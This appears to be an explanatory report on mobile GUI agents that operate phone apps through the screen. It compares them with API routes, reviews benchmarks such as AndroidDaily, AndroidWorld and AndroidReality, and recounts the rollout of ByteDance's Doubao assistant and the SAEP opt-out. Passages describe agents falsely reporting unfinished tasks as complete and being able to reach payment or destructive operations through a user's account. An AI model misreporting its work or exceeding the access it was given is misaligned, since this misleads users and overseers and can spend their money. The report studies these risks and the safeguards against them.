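# Mobile GUI agents: how AI operates phone apps through the screen, and what this means for safety and oversight

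## Two ways an assistant can act inside an app

A mobile GUI agent is an AI system that operates a phone's apps through their graphical user interface (GUI), the buttons, menus and text fields that a person sees and touches. The agent reads the screen and sends taps, swipes and text. An assistant can also use an app through an application programming interface (API), which the app's developer builds so that other programs can call the app's functions directly. Either route can complete the same task, such as ordering a meal, but they differ in who has to agree beforehand and in how much of the app and the user's account the assistant can access.

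### The API route

A user might ask a phone assistant to order a vegetable curry for delivery to their home. On the API route, the developer of the delivery app (the target app, meaning the app the assistant is to operate) has written a function for placing orders long before the request. The function, which we might call placeOrder, takes a restaurant, a list of dishes with quantities, and one of the user's saved addresses. Each input has a type; a quantity, for example, must be a whole number, so "a few" will fail. The developer also describes in ordinary language what the function does, and the assistant's model uses this description to match the function to the request. The model fills in the inputs and the assistant makes a single call. The app checks the call, including whether the restaurant delivers to that address, then either places the order and returns an order number or returns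 an error that identifies the problem.

Android's version of this is AppFunctions, which lets an app declare functions that an assistant can call on the device. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a to-do app whose createTask function takes a title, a due date and a location, and returns the new task. A software library turns such declarations into a file, Android indexes the file, and the assistant searches the index for a suitable function. Developers can use predefined errors to tell the assistant why a call failed. Android grants permission to call other apps' functions only to authorised system assistants, such as Google's Gemini.

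Android checks an assistant's call before passing it to an app. According to utzcoz's 2026 analysis of Android's source code, the system first confirms the calling app's identity. It then checks any policy an employer has set for the phone, whether the assistant has permission and a grant of access to this particular app, and whether the function is switched on. If the call passes these checks, Android sends it to the app along with the assistant's identity. Afterwards it records which assistant called which app, when, and for how long, and keeps the record for seven days. Users can refuse one assistant access to one app without changing anything else.

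Apple's counterpart is the *App Intents* framework, which lets developers declare an app's actions and data in a structured form that Siri and Apple Intelligence can discover and use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is more general. It gives services, on a phone or anywhere else, a standard way to describe and offer their functions to an AI model. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as an open standard that would save developers from building a separate integration for every data source. In the MCP specification, each function has a name and a schema for its inputs, and the server that offers it must validate those inputs and control access. The server returns errors, such as a date in the wrong format, to the model, which can correct the call and try again.

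For years phone assistants mostly worked by calling functions that apps made available. Apple opened Siri to other developers' apps in 2016 with SiriKit, which covered fixed domains such as messaging, workouts and payments, and followed it with App Intents in 2022. Operating apps through the screen became practical for language models once they could take in images. *AppAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) described a Tencent system that operated smartphone apps by tapping and swiping, and contrasted it with Siri's function calls. A month later, *Mobile-Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), from Beijing Jiaotong University and Alibaba, presented an agent that worked from screenshots alone.

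### The screen route

Suppose now that the delivery app has no placeOrder function, or has one that this assistant cannot call. The agent captures a screenshot, the image of the current screen, and passes it with the user's request to a multimodal model, one that takes in images as well as text. The model outputs one action from a small fixed set. The phone executes it, the agent captures a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. An order might run like this:

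| Step | On the screen | The model's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The phone's home screen | Open the delivery app |
| 2 | A start page with a search bar | Tap the search bar |
| 3 | An empty search field | Type "vegetable curry" |
| 4 | A list of restaurants | Tap the first one |
| 5 | The top of a menu, no curry in view | Swipe up |
| 6 | The curry, with a plus sign beside it | Tap the plus sign |
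| 7 | The menu, with a basket button | Tap the basket |
| 8 | A summary with address, card and total | Tap "Place order" |
| 9 | A page confirming the order | Finish |

The agent in *Imagine to Act* (2026) illustrates one of these steps. Its model receives the screenshot, the user's goal and a running summary of the actions so far. It writes a brief thought, a short description of the action it intends, and a machine-readable command with the action's type and parameters. For a tap, the parameters are coordinates on a 1000 by 1000 grid, whatever the phone's screen size, and software converts them to pixels. On a display of 1080 by 2400 pixels, the point (500, 930) becomes the pixel (540, 2232). The agent then waits briefly for the screen to settle before starting the next step.

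A small set of actions is enough because apps rely on the same few gestures. AppAgent had six actions, Mobile-Agent had eight, and *OmniGUI* (2026), a benchmark that also gives agents video and sound from the phone, has thirteen.

"Finish" is one of the actions. In *Imagine to Act*, the model ends a task by reporting it as complete or infeasible, based on its own judgement of what it has seen. With placeOrder, the app returns an order number, but a model working through the screen has to recognise a confirmation page, and it can get this wrong. Reporting a task as done when it is not is called a false completion.

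Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-State Representation for Long-Horizon Mobile GUI Agents*, state the loop formally. At step $t$ the action is

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(I, O_t, H_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \in \mathcal{A}.$$

Here $I$ is the user's instruction, $O_t$ holds the $m$ most recent screenshots including the current one, and $H_{t-1}$ is the history of everything the model has written so far, both reasoning and actions. $\pi_\theta$ is the model, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the fixed set of actions. After $a_t$ the phone shows a new screen, and the loop continues until the model finishes or reaches a step limit. With $m = 1$, the action depends only on the instruction, the current screen and the history.

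The agent needs the history because one screen shows only part of the app's state. While the agent scrolls through a menu, for example, the contents of the basket may be out of sight. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore treats the task as a partially observable decision process, in which an agent has to infer the state from what it has seen and done. The history doesn't fully replace the old screens, because once a screenshot falls out of the window of $m$, only the model's own notes about it remain. Zheng and colleagues describe three recurring failures: agents lose track of the original task, invent progress they never made, and repeat an action because a slow screen made it look as if the first attempt had failed. In one of their examples, an agent keeps trying to remove a bookmark from a list that has not yet refreshed. The same mistake with a "Place order"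 button could result in a duplicate order.

The number of decisions adds to the difficulty. Zheng and colleagues' baseline, a standard agent using the model Qwen3.5-plus, averaged about 13 steps per task on one benchmark and about 65 on another set of tasks. If every step went right 99% of the time and no mistake could be repaired, a 13-step task would succeed in 88% of attempts and a 65-step task in only 52%. These estimates are too low because agents do repair mistakes. When Wang and colleagues asked Mobile-Agent to download Instagram, it took ten steps where a person needed four, and only half of its steps were correct, but it still succeeded. Wrong taps of this kind do little harm as long as they only open the wrong page.

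### Why the developer does not have to take part

The delivery app's developer doesn't have to add anything for the assistant, because the app is already designed so that a first-time user can place an order. Everything an order requires is somewhere on the screen, with a label or a familiar icon. The model interprets the screen using general conventions of app design: a magnifying glass means search, a plus sign adds an item, and the button that commits the user to something is usually large and at the bottom.

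The AppAgent experiments give a rough idea of how far this general knowledge went in an early system. GPT-4 completed 48.9% of 45 tasks across nine apps when it had no information about the particular apps. It completed 73.3% when the agent had first explored the apps by trial and error and written notes on what their buttons did, and 84.4% when the notes came from human demonstrations. Knowing common app conventions was therefore enough for the model of that time to complete about half the tasks, and much of the rest depended on knowing how a given app worked. None of these notes required anything from the apps' developers.

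GUI agents are attractive because they can work with more apps. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, a comparison from Microsoft, point out that mobile developers often restrict outside access to their functions to keep control of their own ecosystems. A GUI agent can still operate whatever the app displays. Google has pursued both routes. McCullough (2026), in *The Intelligent OS*, wrote that Gemini could already use AppFunctions in calendar, notes and task apps, while its first preview of screen automation covered food delivery, groceries and ride-hailing, so the curry order in our example would go through the screen.

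Acting through the screen is slower and less reliable than calling an API. Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft give the example of a calendar appointment, which takes one API call but a series of clicks and form fields on the screen. They also warn that pop-ups and redesigned layouts can break a GUI agent's work. The Tencent group instead counted adaptability to interface changes among the advantages of operating through the screen. A model that checks the screen again at every step can find a button that has moved, which a script of fixed coordinates could not. It has more trouble when a redesign changes what the button does, whereas a developer who maintains an API can keep the old function working while the screens change.

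### Three technical ways in

On Android, an agent can see and touch the screen through three main channels. Who decides whether to allow the agent depends on the channel.

One way is through an accessibility service, a background program that can read the phone's accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen. The phone provides this tree for aids such as screen readers, which speak the contents of the screen aloud for blind people. On the checkout page, the tree might have an entry for a button with the text "Place order" and its position. According to Google's *AccessibilityService* reference, a service can also take screenshots and send gestures, so it has nearly everything a GUI agent needs. Only the user can start one, by turning it on in the phone's settings. The same reference states that these services should be used only to assist users with disabilities, so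 an agent built for general convenience uses them outside their stated purpose. Developers of target apps can't control whether a user turns the service on, but they can protect particular windows, because Android returns an error when a service tries to capture a window with secure content.

Another is Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a debugging connection that developers use to control a test phone from a computer. The agent in *Imagine to Act* sends its actions this way. ADB suits research well because the experimenter controls the phone and can reset it, but few people will attach their phone to a laptop for everyday tasks.

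The third is system-level access, which the phone maker gives to an assistant it has preinstalled. Google's *Android Computer Control*, for instance, lets such an assistant capture screens and send input once the user has granted permission. The phone maker chooses which assistant can ask for that permission. According to Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, the developer is "fully in control" on the API route, using AppFunctions or an MCP server, whereas with Computer Control "the OEM-preloaded assistant is in control" (the OEM is the phone maker).

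The channel does not determine whether the agent works from an image, the accessibility tree, or both. Early models needed a list of the elements on the screen. In the AppAgent tests, GPT-4 completed 2.2% of tasks when it had to give raw screen coordinates, and 48.9% when software had numbered the elements so that it could call for a tap on number 5, for example. But *AppAgent v2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that dependence on a parsed list limited the earlier agent in video players and games, whose controls are often non-standard. Google also warns that entries in the accessibility tree may be out of date because the screen can change at any time.

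Screenshots have since become the main input. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to screenshots being easy to obtain across apps and devices and showing what the user sees. Of the ten systems in its overview, six read only screenshots and four also read the accessibility tree. Those four had the higher success rates on a common benchmark, but the systems also used different models, so the tree may not explain the difference.

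### What the agent can do with the user's account

If placeOrder is the only function the delivery app has declared, the assistant can only place orders there. Even if the model badly misreads the request, it cannot use this function to change the stored card or cancel the account. An agent that works through the screen is not limited to a list of declared functions. Its fixed set of actions limits only the gestures it can make, and a tap can do anything from opening a menu to deleting an address book.

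An agent that works through the screen also loses inputs with defined data types. An API call to order two portions includes the number two, which the app can check before it acts. A screen agent taps a plus sign twice and has to read the count back from the image. If the app refuses a request, the agent sees a line of text or a greyed-out button instead of the specific error an API would have returned.

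The screen route also lacks the automatic record that an agent made the call. When an assistant calls an AppFunction, Android tells the target app which assistant is calling and logs the contact for the user. The log fields that utzcoz lists include the assistant, the app, the time and a link back to the original request, but not the function called or the dish ordered. On the screen route, there is no function call to log. The delivery app receives a tap on "Place order" in the user's logged-in session. Unless the operating system or the agent supplies some other record, the company's order history will show an ordinary purchase by its customer, which makes a dispute harder to resolve if the customer says they never wanted the curry.

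The agent has no account or credentials of its own. It works through the user's logged-in session, so it can do anything the user's account can do. In a delivery app, this usually includes viewing past orders and saved addresses, using stored payment methods and messaging the courier. Much of the agent's usefulness depends on this access. For example, it can carry out a request to "reorder the groceries I bought last week" only if it can look up last week's order. However, the same access also allows it to spend the user's money.

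The security principle of least privilege says that a program should have only the access its current task needs. For the curry, this would mean permission to order from one restaurant, to one address, perhaps up to a certain price. A developer can write a function with roughly those limits. But nothing prevents a developer from declaring a function that does far too much, and the MCP specification recommends but does not require that a person be able to refuse each call. Still, as Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft note, a developer can secure each API function separately with authentication, access control or a cap on the number of calls, while a GUI agent may accidentally reach parts of the interface that perform privileged or destructive operations.

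By contrast, the AppAgent paper, by Zhang and colleagues at Tencent, argues that working through the screen improves security and privacy because the agent needs no deep integration with the system. This argument has some merit if the worry is damage to the operating system's internals. But working through the screen does little to protect a user whose card is on file, since the agent can reach the card through the checkout page without back-end access.

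The screen route makes oversight easier because people can watch the agent act. API calls often run out of sight, and the user sees only the outcome. A GUI agent's taps and typing appear one at a time, so a user who sees it choose the wrong restaurant can step in. This helps only if the user is watching, and people usually delegate an order so they can do something else in the meantime.

Limits on a GUI agent therefore mostly have to come from the operating system, the agent's developer or the user, rather than from the target app's functions. Li and colleagues built an early version of such a limit into AppAgent v2. Before acting, the agent examines the screenshot, and if the next step involves a password, a payment or other private matters, it switches to manual mode. The user completes the step and types "finish", and the agent carries on. This transfer of control to the user is called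 a handover. In the curry order, it would come at step 8, if the model recognises the checkout page.

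## The AndroidDaily test of agents on 94 ordinary apps

A GUI agent needs nothing from an app's developer, so in principle it can operate any app on the phone. Its success rate is hardest to measure on the most popular apps, because their makers keep the code and databases private and researchers can't check them to see, for example, whether an order went through. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark that doesn't need this access, tested twelve models on 350 everyday tasks in 94 such apps. The best model completed 62.0% of them.

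### Everyday tasks on real phones

Most of the team work at StepFun, a Chinese AI company. They chose the apps by download rankings and active-user figures, and gave the most popular apps the most tasks. The top four are the video editor CapCut, the photo editor Meitu and the social apps rednote and Douyin. All four come from Chinese companies, so the results may apply less well to phones outside China.

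Some instructions are exact, such as ordering a luxury car from one place to another, while others, such as "play something funny", leave most of the decisions to the agent. About half of the tasks ask the agent to find or compare information, and the rest ask it to write or edit something or carry out an action such as a booking. Nearly two thirds of the tasks set three or more conditions that the result has to meet.

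The agents worked on real Android phones, using the team's research accounts. Each had one attempt per task, with a limit of 60 steps and 40 minutes. A person watched every session and could stop an agent that was about to do something irreversible. One purpose of the task rules was to keep agents from making final payments, so the scores are better evidence of how well agents prepare an order than of how well they pay for it.

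### Judging success from the screen alone

The evaluator, GRADE, is a vision-language model. Every task has a written guideline in three parts: what the agent must do, how good any text or other output has to be, and what the agent must not do. GRADE goes through the run step by step, reading the screenshots the agent saw and any accessibility data the app provides. It takes notes along the way because the decisive evidence may appear only briefly, such as a price on a page that the agent soon leaves. It then checks the notes against each part of the guideline and combines the results into a pass or a fail. For example, a run fails if the user only wanted to preview an order and the agent fills the basket correctly but then pays.

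To check GRADE, Sui and colleagues had people label 879 sessions over three rounds of review. GRADE agreed with these labels 87.37% of the time, but an evaluator that failed every session would have agreed 76% of the time, because 666 of the sessions were failures. Of the 274 sessions GRADE passed, 86 (nearly a third) had failed. It also failed 25 sessions that had succeeded.

Errors of this kind mostly inflate the scores of weak agents, which produce more failures for GRADE to miss. If the same error rates held for the best model, the two kinds of error would roughly cancel, and its true success rate would be about 65%. GRADE runs on Gemini 3 Pro, and the two highest-scoring agents are also Gemini 3 models, so GRADE may miss the same details as the agents.

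On 100 visually ambiguous runs, GRADE agreed with the expert labels 72–73% of the time, while five non-experts agreed 49–60% of the time without the guideline and 56–67% with it. The non-experts tended to accept runs that looked right but had missed a condition. A phone user who glances at the final screen could easily make the same mistake.

### Where the agents failed

The table gives success rates in percent for six of the twelve models as of May 2026. The Gemini models and ByteDance's Seed1.8 are general-purpose; developers trained the other three specifically to operate interfaces.

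| Model | All tasks | Up to two constraints | Three or more constraints | One app | Two or more apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 | 69.4 | 58.0 | 62.7 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.6 | 74.2 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 41.9 |
| Seed1.8 | 46.3 | 58.9 | 39.4 | 48.9 | 36.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.3 | 54.0 | 35.8 | 47.1 | 24.3 |
| Step-GUI-30A3 | 29.7 | 41.9 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 17.6 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 9.7 | 15.3 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 1.4 |

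Every model did worse when a task had more constraints or involved more than one app. On cross-app tasks, Gemini 3 Flash lost 3 points, Gemini 3 Pro lost 21 and UI-TARS-1.5 lost 23. Speed accounts for part of the difference between the two Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro took 30 seconds per step, twice as long as Flash, and Sui and colleagues found that this often pushed long tasks past the 40-minute limit.

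Slowness also causes wrong taps. In one run the model correctly located a cinema in a list, but before the phone executed the tap, the app inserted an AI-written answer above the list and pushed the cinema down. The tap landed on a different item and opened the wrong page. A person would have seen the list move, but the agent was acting on an outdated screenshot and then needed extra steps to get back.

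The specialised models were mostly faster but made worse decisions. Some lost track of what they had done and repeated the same steps. One moved from its starting screen to a new view, misjudged what to do there, returned to the starting screen and repeated this until it ran out of time.

In the third failure, an agent looking for pizza on a menu that had none tapped a picture of scrambled eggs with tomatoes. When the researchers showed the same model the same image and just asked it about pizza, it correctly answered that there was none. Sui and colleagues suggest that extra material in an agent's prompt, such as the list of permitted actions and the history, can interfere with the model's ability to recognise what is in an image. If so, a model's score on questions about pictures will overstate how well it reads the screen as an agent.

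### Why AndroidWorld scores run higher

Developers more often quote scores from AndroidWorld, a benchmark from Google DeepMind. Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues introduced it in May 2024 with 116 tasks in 20 apps, and their best agent completed 30.6% of them (*AndroidWorld*, 2024). By 2026 several agents had passed 80%.

AndroidWorld checks success by reading the state of the device. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) explains that a program inspects the system through the debugging connection ADB and examines elements of the interface. If the task was to save a contact, the program can look for it in the phone's records. This is more objective than having a model read screenshots, but it requires apps whose data researchers can read, so AndroidWorld uses Android's own apps and open-source ones. They run on an emulated Pixel 6 with a fixed version of Android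 13, which the software resets to a known state. Agents therefore don't have to deal with sudden changes to an app, such as a shopping app's new home page.

In *HyMobileAgent* (2026), the Hy Vision Team reported that its agent completed 82.6% of AndroidWorld tasks but only 42.0% of those in HyMobileWorld, the team's own set of 150 tasks on physical phones. A third of the HyMobileWorld tasks use ordinary Chinese apps, a third use mini-programs (small apps that run inside another app such as WeChat), and a third span several apps. Annotators judged the runs blind.

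The four general-purpose models also lost 27 to 30 points each; Gemini 3.1, for example, fell from 80.2% to 52.0%. HyMobileAgent lost 41 points, and UI-Venus 1.5, another specialised model, fell from 77.6% to 9.7%. The general models probably lost points because the phone tasks are much harder. The specialised models' larger losses look more like an effect of training. The Hy team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing practice tasks, on about 500 AndroidWorld devices alongside a larger pool of real and mock apps. Practice in AndroidWorld's few apps is likely to help more there than in the thousands of apps people might install.

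### Reported scores and re-runs

AndroidWorld results also depend on who runs the test and how. FinalRun, an agent framework that supplies a general model with knowledge about the apps, has a reported score of 97.4%. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a re-run that scored 71.55%, or 83 of the 116 tasks. The original figure may still be correct, because the re-run used a customised container version of AndroidWorld and drove FinalRun with Gemini Flash 3.0, and the original run may have used a different set-up.

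The test set-up alone can change a score by several points. MAI-UI-8B's developers reported 70.7%, but Lim and colleagues measured 61.2% in an emulator and 51.7% in the container. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B's developers reported 69.4%, and the re-runs gave a higher score in the emulator, 75.9%, and a lower one in the container, 66.4%. A five-point difference between scores reported by two developers therefore means very little.

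Step limits vary between tests. AndroidWorld officially allows about ten steps for a simple task. *Coati* (November 2026) reports that the rival agents it compares have settings that plan for up to about 120. Under the official limit, most of their failures came from running out of steps rather than from wrong decisions. A patient user might not mind the extra steps, but scores obtained under different limits aren't comparable.

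The automatic checks can be wrong too. *MAPLE* (2026), also from November, reports an audit that kept only 103 of the 116 tasks as solvable. The other 13 had faulty checks, an unstable emulator or designs unsuited to an agent that works through the screen. In one task, which involves copying expenses from a notes app, the checking script alters the text it is supposed to match. If none of the 13 rejected tasks were solvable, the highest possible score on the full set would be about 89%. A score of 97.4% implies that the audit was too strict for some set-ups, or that FinalRun's original run differed from the standard test in a way that helped.

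### Changing the app, then the phone

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, September 2026) isolates the effect of an unfamiliar app by keeping the task the same and changing only the app. Comparing AndroidDaily with AndroidWorld can't do this because they differ in too many other ways. In the new test, for example, "Set an alarm for 6:00 PM" is the same task in every clock app, and the agent succeeds if the app ends up with an active alarm for that time. The test has 100 tasks and 52 apps, and a person first confirmed that each task was possible in each app chosen for it.

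The 11 agents that worked from the instruction alone completed 38.7% of tasks in AndroidWorld's original apps and 27.3% in new apps of the same kind. On tasks from AndroidWorld, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29 points lower in the new apps. Memorisation can't fully explain the drop, which was about as large on tasks that Tran and colleagues wrote themselves. Some of the new apps may be harder to use, but this is still the most direct evidence against treating a high AndroidWorld score as a sign of general skill with apps.

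Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, kept AndroidWorld's apps and tasks but added 24 disturbances to make the phone behave more like one in daily use. Some change how the screen looks, such as larger text, dark mode or landscape orientation. Others delay or drop the agent's taps or freeze the app, and the rest interrupt the agent with something such as an advertisement, a permission request or a message notification. They paired each of the 116 tasks with one disturbance and tested all eight open-source agents on the same pairings.

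Liu and colleagues ran the six agents from the GUI-Owl family both with and without disturbances, which lowered their scores by 13 to 25 points. The best agent fell from 67.7% to 43.1%. Liu and colleagues report the largest drop, 36 points, for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but this figure is doubtful. They compared its disturbed runs with a score of 64.2% from the developer's own paper. When Lim and colleagues re-ran the model on AndroidWorld without disturbances, it scored 24.1%, slightly lower than its scores under disturbance, so the disturbances may not have affected it much.

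In individual runs, when the layout changed, agents often tapped where they expected a button to be, missed, and tapped the same spot again, in extreme cases dozens of times. When the phone silently dropped a tap, some agents carried on as if it had worked, which could lead them to report an unfinished task as complete. GUI-Owl-32B could record and save an audio clip on an undisturbed phone, but when a security pop-up appeared, it tapped through to the security settings and never returned to the recording. Other agents closed a pop-up correctly but then lost track of the task.

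Message notifications reduced success the most, from an average of 73% to 13% across the six GUI-Owl agents. Judging by the percentages, only five tasks seem to have had this disturbance, so the exact size of the drop means little. Still, notifications are common on phones. When Liu and colleagues had GUI-Owl-7B check its progress before each step, its failures on the disturbed tasks fell from 60 to 50.

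### The same request on different users' screens

Two people who open the same app see different things, because their orders, chats and recommendations differ. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (October 2026), Park, Shim and Gong tested whether an agent that works for one user also works for another. They filled ten simulated apps with content to suit ten invented users, then gave six open-source agents 120 tasks per user. In half of the tasks the agent had to find an item common to all users, and in the other half an item from the user's own content.

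On average the agents completed 50.0% of the tasks, but each agent completed only 17–26% of the tasks for all ten users. Average success for a single user ranged from 43.8% to 53.1%, so no user fared especially badly overall. The agents failed on different tasks for different users.

Some of this could be chance, since an agent may fail a task once and complete it the next time on an identical screen. Park and colleagues have better evidence from the intermediate steps. The share of sub-goals that agents reached was 12 percentage points lower on screens with user-specific content than on screens that look the same for everyone. Choosing from a personal list may be harder than tapping a common menu button anyway, but the mistakes suggest that the content played a part. One agent opened a post with a similar title before it had scrolled far enough to see the right one. Another picked the wrong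 video even though the one named in the instruction was already on the screen.

Developers have difficulty catching such errors in testing because they don't have the user's screen. Training can help somewhat. When Park and colleagues rewarded a model for succeeding on different users' versions of the same task, its average success on unseen users rose from 55.1% to 64.5%, and the share of tasks it completed for all of those users from 20.0% to 27.5%.

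### Newer models

None of these tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. The closest results are for somewhat older models and vary by type of task.

| Test and date | Tasks | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| GMA, August 2026 | 300, from single operations to work across several apps | Qwen3.8-Max 67.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 62.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 60.0% |
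| AppSim-Bench, September 2026 | Simulated versions of real apps | Claude Opus 4.7 50.3% (the best) |
| MobileWorld, scores as of October 2026 | 117, of which 73 span several apps | Qwen-UI-Agent-27B 82.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 70.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 67.5% |

The MobileWorld scores come from a table in *Trace2World* (2026). In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), the leading models reached about 60% on Chinese apps but about 40% on English ones, so language alone probably doesn't explain the low scores on Chinese phones in other tests.

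GMA shows most clearly where the newer models still fail. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios*, built it from working apps for purposes such as shopping, travel and food delivery. On tasks with a single operation, the best model succeeded 93% of the time. The hardest 20 tasks spread the necessary information over four to seven apps. In one, the agent has to work out from a chat poll what to buy, find the budget in an email, compare products in a shopping app and put the delivery in a calendar. No model completed more than four of the 20. Claude Opus 4.7 completed three, although it finished an average of 45% of the parts of each task. On a real phone, a half-finished task could leave the user with an order but no calendar entry, or with the wrong product.

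Newer models will probably raise these numbers, as they did on AndroidWorld. For now, an agent "works across apps" in the sense that it can open and operate almost any app that a person can, but it isn't equally reliable in all of them. Tran and colleagues found that a typical agent's success rate varied between the new apps with a standard deviation of 20 to 37 points, so an agent that orders dinner without trouble in one delivery app may well fail in the next.

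## ByteDance's Doubao phone and the apps that refused it

An agent can also fail because the maker of the target app blocks it. This happened on a large scale in China to the Doubao Phone Assistant, a GUI agent from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. WeChat, Taobao and other apps began to malfunction or log users out within days of the assistant's release in December 2025. ByteDance relaunched it in September 2026 with a formal way for developers to refuse it access to their apps, and by late October they had done so for 166 apps.

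### The December 2025 preview

ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153 on December 1, 2025, at 3,499 yuan (about $495). The phone, an engineering prototype for developers and people in the industry, sold out. Owners could ask the assistant to compare prices or order food, and it would tap through the apps by itself. At first it could operate apps including the shopping apps Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, the social app rednote and the travel service Trip.com (Caixin Global, 2025).

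The assistant was part of the phone's operating system. *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*, by Lv, Li and Zheng, reported that ZTE had given it Android's INJECT_EVENTS permission, which phone makers usually keep for their own system components. Technicians said this access let it read the screen and simulate a user's taps. According to *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026), an article from the technology site GeekPark (极客公园), it could also work in the background, whereas ordinary accessibility tools need the app in the foreground. A user might therefore not see its taps.

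The trouble started on December 2, when WeChat logged some users out after the assistant had operated the app, showing a message about an abnormal login environment. ByteDance withdrew WeChat automation the next day, according to the chronology in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀* (符, 2026). Users of Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and the ticket seller Damai also reported login trouble, crashes and repeated checks that they were human. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank displayed warnings asking users to switch the assistant off before continuing.

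WeChat denied having taken any specific action and suggested that the assistant had triggered existing security controls. This is plausible, since a system that already checks for simulated input would react to a new agent even if nobody at Tencent, WeChat's owner, had decided to target it. But users received no explicit refusal with a stated reason that they could dispute.

On December 5 ByteDance announced its own limits on what the assistant could do. TMTPost's *AI Assistant “Doubao” to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025) lists restrictions on boosting scores and farming rewards, on finance apps and on some uses in games (competitive games, according to 极客公园). China Daily (2025) reported that the same statement called for protecting users' lawful right to use AI. Some media claimed that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives, but a source familiar with the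 matter told TechNode (2025) that this was untrue.

### Payments, confirmations and screenshots

ByteDance set out the assistant's safeguards in a white paper, which the security vendor Phala translated in Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025). If someone calls up the assistant on a locked phone, they have to authenticate themselves before it will do anything sensitive. The assistant asks for a confirmation when an action involves sensitive data or could significantly affect the user's interests. High-risk actions require a second confirmation. ByteDance puts six kinds in this category:

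- changes to permissions and privacy settings
- financial operations and transactions
- control of the system and the device
- operations with legal or compliance requirements
- irreversible operations
- processing of health data

Sources differ on whether the assistant can make payments. The white paper implies that it may carry out a transaction once the user has confirmed it twice. But Lv and colleagues reported that ByteDance's team said on the social network Weibo that the assistant would not act for users on payments or identity checks at all. 符's description of a milk tea order fits the team's statement better, since the assistant fills the basket and leaves the payment to the user. The user then sees the app's own payment page, with the total and the address, whereas a confirmation could show only the agent's own summary of the purchase.

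Both safeguards work only if the assistant recognises that a step is risky, and ByteDance doesn't explain in the white paper how the assistant does this.

Some of the assistant's models run on the phone, including those that recognise text in the user's images. When a request has to go to ByteDance's servers, the phone replaces the account and device numbers with pseudonyms and encrypts the data with a one-time key. ByteDance promises to destroy the key and the data as soon as the model has finished. Its team also said it would not store screen content in the cloud for training. Outsiders could not check these promises in December 2025. ByteDance said it was still building remote attestation, which lets a server prove what software it is running.

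The best-known complaint about the assistant concerns this kind of data. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a viral video in which a user found their bank balance visible on other devices logged in to Doubao. Other users then found card balances, unpaid bills and digital wallets the same way. The original video has since disappeared, though a screen recording survives. One innocent explanation is that Doubao synchronises conversations between devices and the balance appeared in one of them. That would be compatible with a promise not to train on screen content, but few users would expect information from their bank app to appear on a second device.

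OECD's *ByteDance AI Smartphone Triggers App Restrictions and User Harms in China* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists account suspensions, app crashes and privacy concerns. The entry is poor evidence about how often the agent ordered the wrong thing, because the suspensions were the apps' reaction to the agent and wrong orders rarely make the news. The agent probably made such mistakes fairly often, since ByteDance's Seed1.8 failed more than half of the AndroidDaily tasks.

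### What developers can declare under SAEP

The consumer version of the assistant came out on September 14, 2026, and the first phone to carry it, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later from 5,999 yuan. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) reported that ByteDance now offered phone operation only as a beta feature. The feature came with the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets developers allow or refuse screen automation of their apps.

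Developers can set permissions for a whole app, particular pages or particular actions, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). They fill in a form or email ByteDance, which then configures the permissions. A shopping app could, for example, let the assistant search for and compare products but not check out. 罗 (2026) explains in *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名* that developers can also restrict screenshots, simulated input or changes to content separately.

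Before the agent acts, a policy module on the phone decides whether to allow it, based on the agent's identity, the phone's basic security rules, the developer's declaration and what the user has authorised. The *China Entrepreneur* report *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (闫, 2026) adds that the operating system enforces this decision where programs gain access to key system functions. If the developer has refused access, the agent's model can't get into the app by ignoring its instructions.

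Rules for single actions are harder to enforce than a ban on the whole app. 闫 mentions deleting, posting, daily check-ins and prize draws as actions a developer can forbid. But the phone receives a tap at a certain point on the screen, so some part of the system has to work out whether that tap will delete something, and the rule fails if it misjudges an unfamiliar button.

SAEP also provides for a log of who requested each operation, when, on which screen of which app, which rule applied and what happened. The screen route otherwise lacks such a record. In a dispute over an order, the log could settle whether the agent or the customer tapped the button, if the people involved can obtain it.

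### Thirty days without third-party apps

For the 30 days from September 14, the assistant could operate only the phone's system apps, ZTE's and ByteDance's own apps, and the few others whose developers had agreed. After October 14, ByteDance would also gradually let it operate apps whose developers had not responded, according to each app's level of risk. Apps whose developers had refused would stay off limits. Developers could also refuse later, and ByteDance promised to respond within three working days and to switch off automation promptly.

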